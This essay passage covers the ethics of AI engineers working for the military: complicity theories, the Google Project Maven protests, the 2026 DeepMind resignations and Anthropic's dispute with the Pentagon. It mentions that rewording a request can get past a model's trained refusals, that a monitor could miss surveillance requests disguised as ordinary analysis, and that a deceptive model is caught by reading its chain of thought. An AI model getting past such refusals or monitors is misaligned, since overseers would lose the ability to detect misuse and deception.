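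Secrecy makes an engineer's complicity harder to judge. Lepora and Goodin excuse people who had no way of knowing about a wrong, but not those who could and should have found out. An engineer without the right clearance may be unable to learn how officers use a model. But someone who accepts a job knowing they won't find out has at least partly chosen ignorance. Before starting, they can ask which uses the program allows and who reports mistakes to the developers. If nobody will tell them how officers use the model, they should probably judge the job by the worst use that seems likely.

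Software also lets an engineer contribute repeatedly. A worker who makes an artillery shell is finished with it when it leaves the factory, but an engineer may update a targeting model every month. If the engineer could not have known at first that officers would skip their checks, the first release was blameless. But once the engineer reads about the van, each later update is a new contribution made with knowledge of the skipped checks. An update that teaches the model to recognize vans is harder to judge, because it saves some families but also helps keep a reckless program going.

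### Staying to reduce harm

Lepora and Goodin developed their account partly to judge aid agencies that faced a similar choice. In 1994 about two million people fled Rwanda during and after the genocide. The soldiers and militias who had carried it out took control of refugee camps in neighboring countries, hid among the refugees and stole aid. Aid workers knew that their food and medicine strengthened these men, and that many refugees would die if the agencies left.

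Lepora and Goodin conclude that the agencies were complicit and that some were still right to stay, for instance at the height of a cholera epidemic in Goma. They think it more honest to admit to contributing to a wrong for the sake of a greater good than to claim that good intentions make the contribution innocent. Some of the complicity was avoidable. The UN refugee agency asked the camp leaders to compile the lists of people who would receive food, and let them choose the 300 people it hired to keep order.

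An insider who stays to limit harm can look for avoidable contributions of this kind. The tester could keep reporting faults but refuse to sign a summary that hides them. The analyst could collect data on weapons depots but decline to help track families to their homes. The comparison with the camps is weaker in one respect, because doctors in Goma could see and count the people they treated. An insider can often only guess at the harm that might have happened, and anyone who wants to stay can always imagine a future disaster they might prevent.

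### Making weapons and feeding soldiers

John Forge, a philosopher of science, thinks engineers should not design weapons at all, except perhaps in extreme circumstances. In *The Morality of Weapons Research*, he argues that engineers are responsible for how their tools can be used, and that a weapon is a means to harm. He is not a pacifist and accepts that people may defend themselves, but he denies that any weapon is inherently defensive. Even a missile interceptor can help an aggressor attack more safely.

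He also argues that self-defense can justify using a weapon today but not designing one, because a design lasts and nobody can predict who will use it. Mikhail Kalashnikov wanted to defend the Soviet Union, and child soldiers in several civil wars later carried the rifle he designed. The argument applies strongly to targeting models, since anyone who steals the weights can copy the model almost for free.

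Forge's argument probably rules out too much. If engineers in a threatened country all followed his advice, the country would have to fight with old weapons or buy new ones from people with fewer scruples. A design's unforeseen uses may also include protecting people its inventor never thought of. His argument is a better reason to avoid building weapons that are easy to copy than to avoid all defense work. It hardly applies to testers, who produce knowledge about how a weapon fails, unless they go on to fix the weapon.

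In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer drew a different line, between workers who make what soldiers need to fight and those who make what soldiers need to live. In his view, an enemy may bomb a munitions factory with the workers inside, but not the workers' homes. It may not attack the people who grow the army's food, because soldiers would need food even if they were civilians.

One objection is that an army can't fight without food. Fabre (2009), in *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, points out that civilians often participate in wars, so being a civilian does not show that someone has no part in one. Walzer was also asking whom an enemy may attack, not who deserves blame. On his view, an enemy may bomb a munitions worker who is helping a country defend itself justly and has done nothing wrong. A farmer who knowingly feeds an army while it massacres a village might not be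 a legitimate target but could still be complicit.

Walzer's distinction between making arms for soldiers and making their food is still useful for sorting AI jobs. Building targeting models is like making arms, and building software that schedules soldiers' dental appointments is like making food. Work on a general language model can belong to both categories, since the same model might draft supply orders and rank targets.

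### The 80,000 Hours test for harmful jobs

An applicant who has decided that a job would make them complicit still has to decide whether the good it does justifies taking it. 80,000 Hours suggests that they first compare all the benefits with all the harms, including hidden ones such as damage to their character or to the reputation of a movement they belong to. If the harms are larger, it says, they should not take the job.

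The next step is to apply the rough guide of 100 to 1, which the applicant must be highly confident of meeting. People who care mainly about consequences might accept a ratio of 10, and people who put more weight on rights might want 1,000. When the ratio is between 1 and 100, the applicant should probably decline if they would be using harm as a means to an end, if the people harmed have not consented, or if the arrangement is exploitative or unjust.

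Suppose a tester expects a job to do ten times as much good as harm. The harm is a side effect, because the tester does not need anyone to die in order to find faults. But people living near a target have not consented, so under the procedure the tester should turn down the job. Yet under the looser standard that 80,000 Hours applies to side effects, benefits only two to five times as large as the harms would probably be enough. A strict reading of the consent question would rule out nearly all military work, including the defense of a city under attack. The procedure works better if lack of consent is treated as a reason for caution rather than a veto.

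80,000 Hours allows exceptions for emergencies, and thinks the case for an exception in national security is stronger when the applicant has no better option. It warns that people in such careers may have a professional duty to protect one country at another's expense. It also judges actions separately from jobs, and rules out covering up unethical behavior by someone doing important work. A tester in a permissible job would therefore still be wrong to hide a failed test to protect a program they believed in.

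In 2023 a critic in the effective altruism movement accepted that people may sometimes take a harmful job for the greater good, but objected that the 80,000 Hours job board was sending readers to such jobs without telling them. The critic later wrote that changes to the board had mostly resolved the complaint.

A more basic problem is that people who fear human extinction can pass the test too easily. With about 8 billion people alive, someone who thinks their work will cut the chance of extinction by one in a million can claim to save 8,000 lives on average. That is 100 times 80, so the test would let them accept a job that contributed to 80 deaths. 80,000 Hours partly answers this by requiring high confidence and warning that the most impressive estimates of benefit are usually too optimistic. Few applicants could honestly be confident of a one-in-a-million effect, but it is much easier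 to foresee that a targeting system will kill people by mistake.

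## Refusal by employees, from Project Maven to 2026

An engineer who decides that a defense job would do too much harm can turn it down, but the employer will usually interview someone else. Employees of a military supplier have more power because they can refuse together and in public. Google employees who did this in 2018 got the company to give up a Pentagon contract. Employees tried to stop another in 2026, but Google signed it.

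### The 2018 protest at Google

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. By that December, people had marked vehicles and other objects by hand in about 150,000 still images. Engineers used these images to train software to find similar objects in new video, and analysts then reviewed what it found. Google supplied part of the software under a contract worth about $9 million.

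The news site Gizmodo revealed the contract in March 2018. Employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war." They called Maven a "customised AI surveillance engine", according to IT-Online's *Google workers protest Pentagon deal* (2018). They asked Pichai to pull out and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* reported more than 3,100 signatures, and Software Ethics Casebook puts the later total at nearly 4,000. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had 70,000 employees, according to Pulse's *Thousands of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop providing AI*, so almost 6 percent signed.

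Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'* recounts that Google called the work "non-offensive" and said most people had signed before it could explain the project. The software only labeled objects, but an analyst could use the same label to keep a missile away from a bus or to aim one at a truck.

In May, Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees had resigned (summarized for Fortune in Gray 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). University researchers published a letter supporting the protesters. In early June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, which gave the Pentagon most of a year to find a replacement.

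A few days later, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing* (Casilli, 2018) points out that Google also said it would keep working with the military. The protesters had asked for a ban on all warfare technology and got a narrower one. That October, Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, partly because of the principles.

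### Maven after Google

Palantir took over from Google, and Maven kept growing. Its 2020 budget was $221 million, about 25 times the value of Google's contract. By 2024 the version used in the Middle East combined 179 sources of data, and its operators could approve a target and send it straight to a weapons system. By one account, image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to about 1,000, and language models later raised it to 5,000. In 2025 the Pentagon lifted the spending limit on the main Maven contract from $480 million to $1.3 billion, and NATO bought a version. In 2026 Maven was suggesting targets in Iran.

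The protest may have delayed some of this, since a new supplier has to learn the work, but there is no sign of a long gap.

Google's promises on weapons and surveillance lasted more than six and a half years. The company removed them on February 4, 2025, in a post that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, helped write. Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI, which insiders drafted, lasted nineteen months, so a company's voluntary promise is not obviously more fragile than a president's order.

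### Pledges and surveys

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a pledge whose signers promise not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, and not to "support" any of these activities. More than 160 organizations and 2,400 individuals signed at the start. Google DeepMind signed as an organization. Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, signed as individuals.

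Nobody checks whether signers keep the pledge, and there is no penalty for breaking it. It also doesn't define "support". An engineer who designs the trigger of an autonomous weapon clearly supports it, but the pledge leaves open whether someone who improves a general language model supports such weapons when an army is one of the customers.

Two surveys from the same period suggest that AI workers cared more about how the military would use their work than about who was paying. Georgetown's CSET surveyed about 160 AI professionals at American companies for a 2020 report, and roughly three quarters were positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded projects. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They reported in 2021 that 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6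 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics.

These results are dated, because the researchers collected them before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and before anyone sold chatbots to the Pentagon. But they help explain why an "any lawful use" contract is hard to protest against. Such a contract can cover both logistics and targeting, so an employee who would gladly help with logistics may never learn whether they are also helping with targeting.

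### From the 2024 letter to the classified contract

In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 percent of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts. Their main concern was reports about Google's cloud services for the Israeli military, though they wrote that the letter was not about any particular conflict. They wanted leaders to investigate, cut off military users and create a body to prevent such use in future. Three months later, signers complained that they had received no meaningful answer. Protesting had also become riskier for employees. In April 2024, Google had fired about 50 people over sit-ins against the Israeli contract. In October, Microsoft fired Hossam Nasr the day after he organized a vigil for people killed in Gaza, according to In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*.

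The most detailed account of the 2026 protest is *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), by Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who tried to stop the company from signing a classified contract with the Pentagon. He did not think a hundred ordinary engineers could change Google's decision by leaving, but he thought ten people who were very hard to replace might, and perhaps even one. He chose Dean, who had signed the 2018 pledge and helped lead the company's Gemini models.

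Turner collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal. He also drafted 25 pages of contract terms. Under his plan, the chief scientist would appoint a body to review military contracts, and a yearly report would tell all AI employees if Google had overruled it. He deliberately included a few provisions that Google could negotiate away.

Dean publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms, but did not take up Turner's suggestion that he lead the review body. Hassabis sent the plan to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner their assessment. Senior managers kept telling Turner that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

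News of the deal came out in late April. By then, about 600 employees had signed a letter against classified work, and the number later reached about 1,000, a researcher told Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. The contract lets the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose. It includes a statement that the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but lawyers told Nolan that this did not bind the Pentagon. One added that Google would have to remove any safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful.

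Turner left on June 9 without another job. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, resigned around the same time. Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026) quotes his resignation note, titled "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass". He also complained that Google had given up its climate goals to power AI, so the contract was not his only reason. Dean left in August but has not said publicly whether the contract influenced his decision.

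Two more researchers resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to be unable to veto how the Pentagon used its AI, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the interviews. Sofia Liguori had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids. Biddle reports that she stopped working the day after Google announced the contract and used up her sick leave and holiday. In her farewell letter, she urged her colleagues to "stay human".

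### Whether signers broke the pledge

Turner thinks that Dean and Hassabis could not honestly keep both the pledge and their jobs once Google had signed the Pentagon deal. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he gives the pledge's signers three choices: explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say they no longer hold it, or quit. If they do none of these, he argues, governments and companies will learn that safety researchers do not act even when someone crosses their clearest line.

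A signer could reasonably read the 2018 text as allowing the sale of a general model, since that is not the same as supporting a weapon, especially when current language models are too large and slow to run on a drone, as the researcher who spoke to Nolan conceded. But Google has agreed not to control how the Pentagon uses the model, so its executives cannot promise that the military will never build it into such a weapon. Someone who signs such a pledge would do better to name the event that would make them leave, such as a contract with no binding limit on autonomous weapons.

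### The union at DeepMind

In May, 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind voted to seek recognition for their union. Only union members voted, according to Fortune (2026), so the result does not measure the views of the whole staff. Google declined to recognize the union but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On November 12 the union and a larger partner, Unite, asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support to hold a ballot. About 1,000 people would be eligible to join, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

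Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the organizers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Google answers that a union can negotiate only over things like hours and holidays. British law mostly supports Google, because a company that loses a union recognition ballot has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays but not over its customers. Winning the ballot would therefore make it easier for employees to act together, but it would not give any of them the right to refuse a military project.

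Employees also want to be free to criticize their company publicly. DeepMind's contracts forbid researchers from ever doing so, and *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration with the restrictions. Liguori ignored the clause in her contract when she resigned. Steinhorn reports that Google is now considering changing the clause, including for people who have already signed it. If it does, Liguori's public resignation will have led to a change she probably could not have achieved by leaving quietly.

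### When refusal works

A company gives in when it expects to lose more from its employees' refusal than from turning the customer away. Employees can hurt the company more if their skills are scarce, if many of them act together and if the company cannot easily hire others. Their refusal stops the military work itself, and not just their company's part in it, only if the customer also cannot buy from someone else.

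Suppose each engineer who leaves costs Google $1 million in recruiting and delay. In 2018, nine departures would have cost as much as the Maven contract paid, and about a dozen people left. The value of the 2026 contract isn't public, but a contract Google signed with the Pentagon in 2025 was worth up to $200 million. At the same cost per person, 200 engineers would have to leave to match that. Turner's plan makes sense in these terms, because losing one person who led the Gemini project might cost Google $200 million.

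| Condition | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce skills | Companies competed hard for most AI engineers | A few researchers are still very hard to replace, but layoffs and AI coding tools have weakened most engineers |
| Acting together | Nearly 4,000 signatures, almost 6 percent of Alphabet's staff | About 1,000 signatures, roughly half a percent |
| Cost of turning the customer away | A $9 million contract | Perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars, and the risk of being punished as Anthropic was |
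| Other suppliers | Palantir and others, after a handover | Seven other companies with similar agreements by May 1 |
| Timing | Staff protested while the contract still had a year to run | Google signed before many employees knew about the talks |

Google had made it harder for employees to organize. An engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Employees can still act in large numbers when their own jobs are at risk. In July, 4,500 of them signed a petition for protection against layoffs (ABC7 San Francisco, *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections*, 2026), more than four times as many as had signed against the classified contract. This fits the view that employees fear losing their jobs more than they did in 2018, though it could also mean that fewer of them now object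 to military work.

Steinhorn is more optimistic than Nolan about employees' power. Her interviewees said DeepMind's researchers are so hard to replace that the company has not laid anyone off in years. Both accounts are probably right about different people. Employees who maintain ordinary software have lost much of their bargaining power, while those who know how to train the next Gemini model still have a lot. The DeepMind organizers think they should form a union before AI can replace researchers too. That seems wise, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies.

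Turner also saw a weakness in large coalitions of senior people. To stop them from resigning, Pichai could offer large bonuses to just a few of them, and the rest, no longer sure of each other, would probably stay too. Relying on one person avoids this problem, but the plan fails if that person says no.

Timing may matter as much as the number of employees who object, and those who wait for a contract to become public have usually missed their best chance to influence it. If Dean had threatened to leave in March, Google could have kept him by refusing a contract it had not yet signed. By August, it would have had to break an agreement with a customer that had just retaliated against another supplier.

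### Who does the work instead

Critics of the 2018 protest said that it made nobody safer. Robert Work, who had started Maven as deputy defense secretary, thought the software might save hundreds of American lives, and he objected that Google refused to help its own military while running an AI center in China. A more general criticism is that if the most careful companies withdraw, the Pentagon will buy from less scrupulous ones, whose engineers will be less likely to object when something goes wrong. Turner concedes part of this, writing that even if Google had adopted his terms, the Pentagon would have rejected them and xAI would still have supplied its models.

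The history of Maven supports the claim that someone else will do the work. It is weaker evidence that the replacement was less careful, because the public cannot compare Palantir's software with what Google would have built. A company's reputation for scruples also does not guarantee better contract terms. The legal experts Nolan interviewed thought Google's 2026 contract put fewer limits on the government than OpenAI's.

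Even if Google is careful, its engineers may not find out when something goes wrong in a classified network that the company cannot see into. Hassabis has defended working with governments partly by saying he wants a seat "at the table" when safety questions come up. Turner asks what that seat produced, since the contract contained no binding limits. Turner allows that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, and notes that Google did withdraw from bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. People inside Google still seem able to stop a project that is plainly a weapon, but they seem to have much less influence over a general model that might become part of one.

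Refusal can also weaken the employees who remain. Those who leave are often the ones who objected most, so their departure makes the next contract easier to sign. Liguori, for example, was part of the union effort until she resigned. But she and Turner reached far more people from outside than they could have through an internal discussion channel.

The protests made Google look like an unreliable supplier to the Pentagon, which their organizers may not have expected. Some officials still hesitated to rely on the company in March 2026 because it had left Project Maven eight years earlier, according to a New York Times article that Turner quotes. The brief that Dean and other researchers signed for Anthropic added to their doubts. These doubts may have delayed the classified contract by some weeks. Google's earlier refusal also gave the Pentagon a reason to demand terms that no company could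 later back out of.

The effect on public norms is harder to measure. In 2018 the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board for the ethical principles it later adopted, probably in part to reassure engineers who had watched the Maven dispute. The protesters seem to have helped the insiders who wanted such principles, though neither group was working for the other. For several years it was also normal for large AI companies to say they would not build weapons. By May 2026 that had changed. The Department of War could name eight companies with agreements to supply AI for its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

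Public pressure can still change the terms of a deal. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned on "principle" over the company's deal with the Pentagon. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The boycott may have mattered more than the resignation, because a company can replace one employee more easily than thousands of customers.

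Most of the people who refused in 2026 were not mainly worried about losing control of AI. Biddle contrasts Liguori with researchers who quit over fears that AI would turn against humanity, and a DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Americans in the field seem to worry more about this than about military contracts. Turner is an exception, and his argument about control complicates the case for refusal. Researchers can often catch a deceptive model by reading its "chain of thought", the notes it writes while working through a problem, but Google's staff cannot read those notes on a classified military network. Turner expects that, by default, nobody there will be trained to do this. He hopes the military will develop the expertise, but some of the best people to hire or train for it are the researchers most likely to refuse.

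## Working for the military on conditions

A company or an employee can agree to help the military within written limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this from 2024. According to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, it worked with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to put the first leading AI model on classified American networks. By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved most of its classified AI work to other suppliers because Anthropic would not give up its last two limits.

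### How a supplier can limit a customer

| Limit | How it works | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The customer promises not to use the model for certain things | Both sides by agreement, or the customer by changing supplier |
| Trained refusals | The model declines certain requests | The company by retraining, or sometimes a user who rewords the request |
| Monitoring software | A program flags or blocks suspicious use | Whoever runs the program |
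| Cleared company staff | Employees with clearances work beside the users and can notice misuse | The government, by withdrawing a clearance, or the company, by recalling them |

Anthropic relied mainly on contract terms. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of the company's two lawsuits, explains in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and could not see what the military typed. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, included software that scored requests for risk, but the software could not block them and Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic would probably have learned of a violation only from a leak.

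Training a model to refuse certain requests works even when nobody monitors its use, but it can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which declined some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Staff with security clearances can judge a request in context, but they are not allowed to tell uncleared managers at their own company what they have seen.

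### From a contract to a ban

Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser rules than it gave the public. The military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had few complaints at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million.

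That fall, officials wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

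Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave technical reasons for the limits as well as moral ones. He told Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that legislators had not foreseen. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

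Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that officials usually keep for foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government needed it.

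Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Meanwhile, American forces were using Claude, through Maven, to help choose targets in Iran.

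### Why the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic

The Pentagon had better arguments than Hegseth offered in his post about "corporate virtue-signaling." A commander needs to know before an operation that the software will work. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. They may have meant to offer flexibility, but an officer under missile attack can't wait for a company's permission.

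Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. News reports linked the question to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told officials before the designation that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

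The Pentagon first suggested that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government shifted its argument to future versions, since models go out of date quickly and Anthropic would train every replacement. *Judge* (Huamani, 2026) reports that government lawyers argued a model is so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate it like hardware. Most AI safety researchers would agree that testing cannot rule out hidden behavior. But the same is true of every other company's models, and Lin records that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than the others. The remaining difference was trust, which Michael said Anthropic had damaged by becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press.

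### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She found no good evidence that Anthropic would do this and concluded that officials had illegally punished it for criticizing them. She cited Michael's email and the government's continued work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to use Mythos. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

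On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. He thought Anthropic's good intentions made no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He also rejected the retaliation claim. In a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal, and that the Pentagon acted only after the company refused the contract term.

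Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She took "manipulation", which the law lists alongside sabotage, to cover deliberate deception but not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. On the majority's reading, a company that trains almost any refusal into a model might qualify as a risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors are now uncertain of their legal position.

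On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials supported the request, including Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. They wrote that the Pentagon had not explained why it should have mass domestic surveillance at all. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed decisions favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not answered by early December. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling prevents it from banning contractors' other business with Anthropic.

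A victory in court might not bring the work back. The Pentagon's technology chief said that 90 percent of its classified AI workload had already left Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

The refusal may have hurt Anthropic less than its lawyers feared. They told Lin that the full set of measures could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026. But according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the appeals judges noted in April that Amodei had told employees the public saw them as "the heroes" and that Claude was second in the App Store.

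### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's announcement. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, defended it in a personal post, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, although he would have preferred OpenAI to stay out of weapons and spying. He wrote that the contract bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to direct lethal autonomous weapons or to conduct domestic mass surveillance, including by analyzing data bought from brokers. OpenAI would run its own safeguards and send its own engineers, and for now it would not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA. Barak admitted that the Pentagon gave up little by accepting the limit on weapons, because a drone that has to survive jamming cannot depend on a model in a distant data center.

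He trusted the safeguards more than the contract's wording. Mass surveillance takes an enormous number of requests, so a monitor can miss most of them and still detect the surveillance. If the monitor flagged only one abusive request in 1,000, someone who made a million abusive requests would set off about 1,000 warnings.

Readers replied that the requests might look like ordinary data analysis and set off no warnings. They also feared that OpenAI would keep no record of classified use. One quoted a procurement lawyer, Jessica Tillipman, who said a contractor usually cannot end a government contract just because the government has broken it. Barak thought a lawsuit was very unlikely but would at least expose any surveillance. But somebody would have to notice the surveillance first, and on a classified network OpenAI's engineers may be the only outsiders able to.

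Many OpenAI staff were uneasy. One reader counted almost 100 OpenAI employees and almost 1,000 Google employees among the signers of a petition called Not Divided. Employees of both companies also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Barak himself called the possible designation of Anthropic "terrible".

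In September, contract records showed that the Pentagon had also tried to reduce the limits inside the model. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document in which the Pentagon asks for a special version of the model with "minimal refusal rates". The document expands OpenAI's 2025 contract, and both sides signed a related document on February 6, three weeks before the deal that Barak defended. OpenAI says it rejected the clause and that the final contract does not contain it.

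The news site The Intercept, which sued for the records, had asked only for final contracts, and nobody had marked the document as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. The Pentagon clearly wanted the clause at some point, but the public cannot tell whether OpenAI ever accepted it.

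A military request for a model that rarely refuses can be legitimate. A bomb disposal team, for example, needs a model that will answer questions about explosives. But a general demand for few refusals would also make the model less likely to refuse improper requests, unless the company tested its responses to those separately.

### The agreements of May 2026

By May 1 the Pentagon had named eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, that had agreed to supply AI for its classified networks. Lawyers doubt that the limits in Google's contract bind the Pentagon, and the public knows less about most of the other agreements. Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that even the 2025 contracts became public only because The Intercept sued.

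Having so many suppliers makes it easier for the Pentagon to reject conditions. When Claude was the only leading model on classified networks, replacing it meant months of work. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). A supplier that now asks for a binding limit has to offer something the other seven cannot, or persuade some of them to ask for the same limit.

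### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and said the decisions belonged to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, also objects to such a veto. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues in an AFPI statement that it cannot become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

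This objection is serious, and people who like Anthropic's limits may see its force more easily by imagining limits they dislike. A company with a near-monopoly on military AI could refuse to let the United States use its systems to defend an ally, and voters could not remove its executives. The objection is also strong when a supplier can decide case by case, as the proposed phone calls would have allowed.

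This argument is much weaker against a limit that both sides know before they sign. A seller who declines to provide something leaves the decision with the government, which can buy elsewhere or build its own. Anthropic offered to help it do so. The government may also reasonably refuse to buy a product with conditions attached, and even stop its contractors from building that product into weapons, since it would then indirectly depend on Anthropic's terms. But banning contractors from using Claude in their civilian business has nothing to do with who commands the army.

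"Any lawful use" is also less democratic than it sounds, because although Congress makes the laws, the executive's own lawyers usually decide what those laws permit in secret programs, and courts may never review their reading. Where Congress has not acted, as with government purchases of Americans' location data, a supplier's limit is a poor substitute for a law, but a supplier that keeps its limit while Congress decides does not override the voters.

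### What one employee can ask for

Anthropic negotiated written terms in its contract with the military, but a safety-motivated person who takes a government job has much less power to do this. Anthropic was a supplier with many other customers, and it could take the government to court. A civil servant gets a standard appointment, has one employer and takes an oath, and their manager can assign them new duties. A manager who promises to keep someone off targeting may leave within a year, and the next one can ignore the promise. People in uniform have even less choice.

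Federal law protects most civilian employees who refuse an order that would require them to break the law, but not those at the main intelligence agencies. This protection is roughly what Hegseth offered suppliers, and it gives employees no general right to refuse lawful orders they consider wrong. A tester who objects to lawful surveillance can ask for a transfer or resign.

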